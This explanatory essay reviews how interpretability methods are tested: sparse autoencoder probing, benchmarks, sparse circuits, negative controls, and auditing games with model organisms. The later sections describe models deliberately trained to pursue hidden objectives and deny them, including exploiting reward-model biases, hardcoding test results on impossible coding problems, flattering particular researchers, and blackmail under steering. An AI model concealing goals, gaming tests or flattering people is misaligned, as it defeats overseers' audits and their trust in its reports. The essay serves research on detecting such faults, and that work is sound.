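SAEs did help with the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. It removed this difference and several others before the final comparison. This improved the linear probes too, so the results somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed. But simpler methods might have found the same flaws. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple alternatives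 matched SAEs at spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data. Kantamneni and Engels, the lead researchers, wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline, meaning a simpler method to compare with. They also suspected that reconstruction loss was a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

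The DeepMind team's reconstruction scores hadn't shown that its SAEs failed to isolate the concepts needed for an important task, even though the model's activations contained a direction that worked. The team couldn't determine why the SAEs failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, or the SAEs might have learned those concepts badly. A sparse probe might also have picked up accidental correlations as easily as the real signal, if those correlations had features of their own. Other groups had found similarly poor results with SAEs for probing, steering, and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Based on its own results and theirs, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

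One commenter thought the test was unfair because an SAE's features contain less information than the activation they describe, which gives a linear probe with good labels an advantage. The model might also have its own concept that is close to the datasets' definition of "harmful intent" but not identical, and the SAE might have found that one. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict what the model will do next, such as refuse. The objection is a good one if the aim is to understand the model, but an evaluator who already has reliable labels needs a detector that works, and the linear probe performed better at detection.

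Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who also commented on the results, was more interested in cases where reliable labels are impossible to collect. A model that outputs what people already believe and a model that outputs what it represents as true might behave identically on all the available data, so a probe trained on that data couldn't learn to distinguish them. Someone who could interpret the model's parts might still tell the two apart. Marks had tried this approach on an easier problem, removing gender cues from a classifier of people's professions. It worked, but so did deleting gendered words, and Marks accepted that this was a reason to be less confident that the method would work on harder problems.

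Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be worse for acting on concepts researchers can already name, but are especially good for discovering ones nobody has thought of. They argue that most of the conflicting results fit this pattern. The DeepMind team holds nearly the same view.

### What three benchmarks found

Three groups published broader benchmarks in early 2025. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs mainly with one another, using eight evaluations. One covers the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity. Another measures how well a language model's description of each feature predicts when the feature is active. Others test whether a few features can detect a known concept, whether one kind of knowledge can be removed without damaging the rest, and whether a general feature stops activating when a more specific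 one applies. Across more than 200 SAEs trained for the benchmark, better scores on the usual measures didn't reliably bring better practical performance. Choosing by reconstruction alone would have ruled out the Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than its rivals but separated concepts much better.

Even a score for interpretability can mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE in which nearly every feature responds to one pair of adjacent tokens, while a few features that people can't interpret do all the reconstruction. Its average interpretability score would be excellent, because the trivial features are easy to describe and each counts as much as an important one. They recommend weighting features by how often they are active. That fixes this example, but a rare feature that matters for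 safety would then count for very little.

*AxBench* (2025) compares SAEs with other ways to steer a model or detect a concept. In the steering test, the method has to make the model include a given concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction. A second model judges whether the answer contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. On the two Gemma models tested, SAEs were not competitive at either steering or detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning, and the difference between average activations, described earlier, was among the best detectors.

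Later work has softened that verdict. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, by using labelled examples to choose and name the SAE features. The original result therefore reflected how researchers chose and labelled features as well as what the dictionaries contained. However, the new method needs supervision, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they didn't. The paper also found evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, although it is half of what SAE designers had been trying to improve.

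The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers circuits as well as features, with four tasks and five models. In one track, a method ranks a model's components and connections by their importance for a task. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked ones, measures how much of the model's behaviour remains, and repeats this for circuits of different sizes. In the other track, a method tries to find where the model stores a particular variable, such as an intermediate result. The benchmark changes the value there and checks whether the output changes as expected.

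The methods that did best at finding circuits either estimated each component's effect on the output or learned directly which components to keep. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn which directions hold a variable, did best at finding variables. SAE features did no better than the model's raw neurons. This is less surprising in light of later work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in one main type of layer describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, which also fits Cammarata's audits.

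MIB is still in use and has a public leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a competition based on it. Entrants improved scores for finding circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable, and they substantially improved scores for finding variables by using non-linear methods. Some of these gains may not be gains in understanding, because a sufficiently flexible method can build a variable out of whatever information is present, even if the model doesn't store it in that form. Researchers prefer simple probes for the same reason.

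### Circuit size as a target

A measured target served basic science better in a project at OpenAI. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, which set the strength of each connection, to be zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so the model was less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

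To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. One asks whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. A pruning program learned which nodes (neurons and similar small units) to keep, balancing the model's loss on the task against the size of the circuit. It froze every other node at its average value. The researchers then counted the remaining connections and averaged the counts over the tasks. They plotted this average against the model's loss on ordinary code, their measure of its capability.

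Sparse models needed circuits about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models with the same capability. Making a model sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Larger models offered a better trade-off, and when the number of non-zero weights was held fixed, they had smaller circuits and also predicted code better. Plotting circuit size against capability helped the team see which changes to training were worth pursuing.

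Gao and colleagues regarded circuit size as only a proxy, so they spent about a day on each of three circuits working out what the parts did. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. When the quoted text is about to end, an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, finds the opening mark and copies its type. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything except the circuit, but it performed much worse when they removed only the circuit.

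Their second circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Averaging is a poor way to count, and the researchers could predict how it would fail. Stray opening brackets in a comment before the list should raise the average, and a very long list should dilute it. Both tricks fooled the model. Dilution also fooled dense models of similar capability, which the researchers had not pruned or trained to be sparse.

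These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the sixteenfold figure, because the pruning program did not optimize for them. The result is still modest. The researchers chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes this as a downside worth accepting for very clean circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and does not guarantee that it will extend to more capable systems. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights across all the training text, a harder test than explaining them on one chosen task.

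Circuit size can also mislead. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with simple English sentences and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsensical task. After a sentence opening such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he". It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed a larger circuit, but the model had presumably never learned that rule, so the program must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

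In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. All the examples used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Many of the pruned circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so these circuits were inaccurate descriptions of it.

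Drori had made the problem worse by choosing the method that scored better. Setting unused nodes to zero gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, so Drori switched to zero early on. Drori later thought that averages might have given a more accurate picture, though with circuits of around 100 nodes. A commenter explained that pruning a large network can produce a misleadingly good score by removing important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, so that a circuit scores well only if it works under the worst choice.

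Drori's results are evidence against the pruning program, but they don't show whether sparse training itself is a good idea. The bracket predictions are unaffected, because Gao and colleagues confirmed the dilution effect on the whole model. The results do cast doubt on the sixteenfold figure, and Drori recommends checking it with a more faithful pruning method.

A related problem may affect the method behind the Dallas example. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts and still give the right outputs. The demonstration used a toy model with a known circuit, so it doesn't show how often this happens in a language model.

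### Choosing and checking a proxy task

A Google DeepMind team proposes proxy tasks as a remedy for misleading scores. Researchers first explain how their work could make advanced AI safer. They then pick an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, and look for something they can measure today that should track progress toward it. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. The team thinks reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test because it isn't tied to a clear North Star.

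Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this process in a project the team supervised. They wanted more control over what a model learns from fine-tuning. Training data sometimes contains misleading cues that developers can't remove, such as hints that the model is in training, so their North Star was to stop a model learning from such cues. For the proxy task, they put a misleading cue in every training example and tried to keep the model from relying on it without changing the data. That restriction made the task usefully hard, because they couldn't simply clean the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

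Researchers can add other restrictions to make a current model stand in for a future one. For example, future systems may produce work too advanced for people to judge. Researchers could imitate this by not reading the model's outputs themselves and showing them only to a weaker model.

A falsifiable prediction can also serve as a proxy task, provided that it tests an understanding of something that matters for safety. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses requests, removing that direction should make it answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and it does. The bracket attacks are predictions of the same kind, but Nanda's team would want a convincing reason to expect any lesson from such a small model to carry over.

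In another project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier step. The base model could continue sensibly from "Wait" if someone supplied the word. This suggested that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test the idea, the researchers had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Although the researchers hadn't planned this test at the start, it was valuable because it could have failed.

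A weak prediction proves little, because many interventions change a model's behaviour in some way. The team therefore asks for predictions that would be surprising if the explanation were wrong, preferably stated without interpretability's own concepts. For example, showing that steering along a direction changes how often a model blackmails someone is more convincing than showing that a feature looks like awareness of being tested. If a project offers a new method rather than an explanation, the team also expects a comparison with simpler methods, which the SAE work showed to be necessary.

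### Goodhart's law and the "trap"

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Part of the problem is luck. If 100 deception detectors each have 80% accuracy, and each is tested on its own independent set of 100 questions, the best score will probably be around 90%. A fresh test would correct this, but it would not help if every available test had the same flaw. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions, and on a second benchmark made in the same way, but would miss a strategic liar.

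The team recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxy tasks. They should ask how a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal, try the method on different data, and replace the task if it no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't include a way to recognise when a task has stopped tracking the goal. For a goal such as detecting deception in future models, nobody can measure the goal itself and compare it with the proxy. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

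The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), thinks the problem is the programme itself. Interpretability research can be judged by how much it helps people understand models or by how much it improves a chosen metric, and Yogesh expects the second standard to crowd out the first because its results are easier to see. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but researchers who do it have to compete with black-box methods that skip that work. The projects that survive are the ones that scored best on the metric, whether or not anyone learned much from them. One of Yogesh's examples is the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into readable text but can describe thoughts that the activations don't contain. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

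The history of SAEs gives this argument some support. SAEs do worst on detection tasks, which are easy to score because the labels already exist. If Peng and colleagues are right that SAEs are best at finding what nobody has thought to label, a field that relied on such tasks would undervalue SAEs. But the DeepMind team recognized this advantage even as it reduced its SAE research, so its metrics hadn't led it to overlook discovery. The choice Yogesh offers is also too stark, because when a prediction serves as the proxy task, as with the bracket attacks, the same result counts by both measures. The crowding out that Yogesh fears is a bigger danger when researchers compare methods by a single score, as on a leaderboard.

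Lindsey's team at Anthropic starts from an interesting question or behaviour, tries probes, features and steering until it understands it, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. In a project with Christina Lu, the researchers began by asking what a model's "Assistant" character is. They explored for a month or two and found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent the character. They could then test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. The Google DeepMind team doubts that the project would have got anywhere if it had begun with such a task. But the Google DeepMind team attributes Lindsey's success partly to unusually good judgement and to early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find. It still advises most researchers to set a time limit.

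A final check works only if researchers haven't already used it to make their choices. Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from thinking it was in a test to see how often the model would then misbehave. The team could tune the steering until the model stopped showing signs of this awareness, but not to produce more misbehaviour, because the resulting rate would then be weak evidence about the model. In practice, the two measures were hard to keep separate, because several steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. The measure that was safe to optimise therefore couldn't determine which direction to trust.

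## Negative controls that show when a convincing explanation is wrong

In a negative control, researchers apply a method where there is nothing to find and check whether it still returns a persuasive answer. Jacob Drori's nonsensical grammar rule was a negative control, and a pruning program still found a small circuit for it. Suppose a method gives a convincing explanation 90% of the time when the proposed mechanism exists and 80% of the time when it doesn't. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds that the mechanism exists by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1.

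*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a famous negative control from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

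### Early controls and illusions

Interpretability researchers began with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A second test compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the weights or the training data.

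Negative controls can also mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a sanity check depended on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when the researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Perhaps when an image has a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything.

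Researchers often name a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that in BERT, an early language model from Google, a neuron examined this way could seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex. The same happened with combinations of neurons. One possible reason is that a direction can match a concept within one dataset but not across text in general. Researchers name SAE features in much the same way, so the same caution applies to them.

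Interventions can also support a wrong explanation. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match. They sometimes copy only the part that lies along a few chosen directions, to show that those directions carry a particular feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the output can change as expected because the patch activates a parallel pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally. Researchers can therefore control a behaviour and still be wrong about how the model usually produces it.

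### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAEs using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. As a control that should score no better than chance, they also gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

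A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation for each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used the explanation to judge which marked tokens had really activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. An evaluator who saw only the largest model's scores couldn't have told whether the SAE came from a working language model or from one with random weights.

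One feature from an untrained network responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes, so it tracked a token rather than a concept. Another, from a network with random weights, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The Llama model's explanation was nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A random network produces something close to what Smith and colleagues had imagined, an SAE full of trivial features that scored well for interpretability.

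A simple calculation shows how a random network can yield such features. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions plus noise:

x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, z lists the features' strengths, most of them zero, and ε is the noise. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is:

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The random layer changes the directions and the noise but not the strengths z, which are still mostly zero. An SAE may therefore be able to recover much the same features after the layer as before it. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which in toy experiments seemed to preserve the sparse structure and perhaps even add to it. Heap and colleagues don't know which effect matters more in language models.

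They did find a measure that separated the networks, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones it was usually lower and didn't grow. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. The SAEs had therefore found something the model had learned, but the average score didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their experiments cover a single family of models, and they note that earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess found clearer differences between trained and random networks.

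### Comparing probes with random networks

Probes can also succeed on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test. Researchers train a probe on the real network, train the same kind of probe on many randomised copies, and compute:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

A small p means that a random network would rarely do as well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

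The paper applies the test to probes that use BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences to predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies with random weights. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can presumably learn which words tend to appear in good reviews. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the embeddings.

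Another experiment had a more positive result. Probes in earlier research could read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names, which might mean that the model had built a map of the world. In Pythia-160m, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The model had learned some geography beyond what was in the embeddings, but comparing the results only with guessing would have made its layers seem to have learned much more.

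A probe that works equally well on a random network may still be useful to an alignment evaluator. If certain words reliably accompany dangerous requests, the probe can flag those requests by detecting the words. But its success is then little evidence about the model's own computation, and a classifier that reads only the text might work as well, whereas white-box methods were supposed to provide information that the text doesn't.

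### How many explanations fit the same network

Random networks test whether a method finds structure that isn't there. Even when a network does compute something, there may be several incompatible explanations of how. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

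The researchers looked for every part of the network that could compute XOR on its own, and found 85 such circuits. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 altogether.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

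Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts may exaggerate the problem for real models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an interpretation can easily fit them all. When the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more, and the experiments can't show which difference matters more. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to demonstrate it, which seems fair.

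*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a smaller example that shows where the ambiguity comes from. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. It outputs 1 if either of them is 1, so its output always equals X. A researcher who sets B to zero finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour, while another who sets A to zero finds the same about B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't determine which explanation to choose, because A and B are interchangeable.

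Setting A to 1 while X is 0 reveals more, because the network outputs 1 and someone who thought only B mattered would have predicted 0. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that uses only A, leaving the one that uses both. If a developer blamed a harmful behaviour on A alone and removed A, the behaviour would continue through B. The right intervention is obvious in this example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which one will expose a second pathway.

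An evaluator can often accept several explanations if they all predict the same behaviour. But if they predict different behaviour in situations outside the test, the evidence from inside the network fits a safe mechanism and an unsafe one equally well, which is the same problem Santos-Grueiro described for behavioural tests.

### Doctors, men and the format of a question

A question is underdetermined when the data fit more than one answer. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* with a thought experiment in which a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one. The model may have used the masculine either because Spanish defaults to it or because the model associates doctors with men.

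Suppose that in a model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the sentence is about a doctor, and that makes the model write the masculine "el". The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or it could be detecting men, in which case it is only helping the model use the correct grammar. The training data can't show which reading is right, so researchers would need to test the model on sentences about women who are doctors and men who aren't. Until they do, they can't treat the neuron's activity as evidence that the model is biased.

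Probes have the same problem when each label comes from a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction, and one for abduction (choosing the best explanation of some observations). A probe on the 32nd of the model's 40 layers identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Because each kind came from only one benchmark, the probe could have been detecting the benchmark's wording and layout, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model reasons in three distinct ways.

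The researchers then removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is close to chance, and they concluded that the original result was entirely due to format. That conclusion is too strong, because each benchmark always coincided with one kind of reasoning. Removing all traces of the benchmark therefore also removed whatever a linear probe could use to identify the reasoning, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did reason in three ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed a real signal. The number of answer options can't be the whole explanation, because the probe was still almost perfect when they compared only the two benchmarks with four options. Their results do show that probes trained on data like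 this can't distinguish reasoning from format, which is enough to undermine claims based on such probes.

A better-designed experiment tested probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, but the two also look different. For *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using exam-style questions and real users' messages of similar length. Another model then rewrote users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten messages as evaluations. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect.

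Devbunova trained a second probe on data in which both tests and ordinary use came in both formats, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as recovering a genuine signal about context. That may be right, but the evidence is limited. The conversational "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, used as a stand-in, and Devbunova trained and tested the probe on the same sources, so it could have learned to recognise those sources. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks. These prompts resemble real harmful requests, so the model may have been unable to tell they were tests, but a safety team relying on either probe would still have had no warning.

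### What the usual remedies repair

Defenders of interpretability often answer these criticisms by intervening on the model. This can show whether the model uses what a probe detects, but it works best with a control, since any large enough intervention may change what a model does. Sahoo and colleagues compared steering between kinds of reasoning with steering in 20 random directions at the same strength. Steering in their chosen direction corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for the random directions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they used at most 15 questions, so they might have missed a real effect.

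Intervening on the neuron doesn't show which reading of the doctor example is right, because forcing it on would produce "el" under either one. Interventions don't guarantee a unique explanation either, since all 159 matches in the XOR network passed an intervention test perfectly. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described arise from the intervention itself. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who work on a related method, replied that an explanation that lets researchers predict and control a model is still useful. That is a good answer if the aim is to steer the model, but an evaluator usually wants to know what the model does when nobody intervenes.

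Randomised baselines stop researchers from crediting a network with structure that was already in its input. They also take fairly little compute, because 20 random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold and nobody has to retrain the model. But a trained network may represent the layout of an exam question more clearly than a random one does, so a probe that detects only format could still pass. Randomising the whole network tests whether training contributed anything, whereas randomising everything except the embeddings tests what the later layers added.

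Tests on unfamiliar data are the most direct remedy for format confounds and for the illusion in BERT, and they often reveal failures. Lee and colleagues cite an SAE feature for refusing requests that was found with chat data and did not carry over to ordinary web text. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one probe had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark and fell below chance on another. The best of the ten probes had a median of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. Success on new data is harder to interpret, because the test covers only the differences that someone thought to include. For example, a thousand new sentences about male doctors would not make the neuron's meaning any more certain.

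Another defence is agreement between different methods. If a probe, a circuit and a behavioural test all support the same conclusion, it is less likely that each went wrong in its own way. This only helps if the methods have different weaknesses. Several methods applied to the same sentences about male doctors could all support the same mistaken reading. Sahoo and colleagues present three analyses as converging on their conclusion, but the agreement adds little. One analysis could hardly have turned out differently, and another was the small steering test. In the third, they compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each kind and found a match 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% expected by chance.

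A method could pass every negative control by rarely finding anything. These controls help measure false positives, but to measure sensitivity, researchers need models with a known fault.

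## Whether the methods find faults that were planted

To get a model with a known fault, researchers usually train one to misbehave in a particular way. They often also train it to deny this when asked, then give it to investigators who don't know what is wrong with it. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a well-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They chose a fault that could plausibly arise by accident. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have systematic biases, so they sometimes give high scores to answers people wouldn't prefer, and a language model can learn to exploit those biases.

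Marks and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of exploiting such biases. They trained it on documents that described the biases, then trained it to act on some of them and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to act on, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it had practised. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count this check among the strongest in the field.

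Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also used behavioural attacks and searched the training data. The game is therefore good evidence that access to weights and training data helps, but rather weak evidence for interpretability in particular, because a team that can read the documents from which a model learned its objective may not need to look inside the model.

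Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a version that anyone can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Cooney and colleagues asked it 22 yes-or-no questions about itself. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether it had a secret objective. It also claimed to have a secret objective of taking over the world, which nobody had trained into it. Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model it was built from, wrongly confessed on four of the 22 questions. Such a model may have no reliable knowledge of its own objective, so a denial isn't necessarily a lie.

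Games with human investigators are hard to repeat because nobody can play again after learning the answer, so Anthropic researchers began using AI agents instead. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel had found seven of ten planted behaviours.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues wanted to know which tools such an agent needs. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code.

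The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it in PRISM-4. Within each half, they used weaker and stronger training against confessing. The stronger training penalised confessions as well as rewarding evasive answers.

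The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This criterion is generous, because nine wrong accusations would matter in a real audit. The researchers did 16 runs for every model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no chat format, so that it no longer responds as an assistant. Another tool gets the model to write the user's message instead of its own. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer. None of these helped when the investigator had to write the inputs itself. When an auxiliary model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, success rose to 58.0% for text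 completion, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6% for prefilling.

White-box tools helped less, and only on some models. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which reads a next-token prediction from a middle layer) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

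The comparison was not quite even, because the white-box tools, except for steering, used the same 50 generic prompts every time and the investigator couldn't choose others. The best black-box tools wrote new scenarios on each call and accepted hints. If a model favours only Anthropic researchers, its activations on a generic prompt may contain no sign of this, and no white-box tool helped with that behaviour. Getting the model to write user messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models that all had the weaker concealment training, which may partly explain why the gains disappeared elsewhere. AuditBench shows that these tools were less effective than good prompting, but a tool that could examine activations on well-chosen prompts might do better.

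### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

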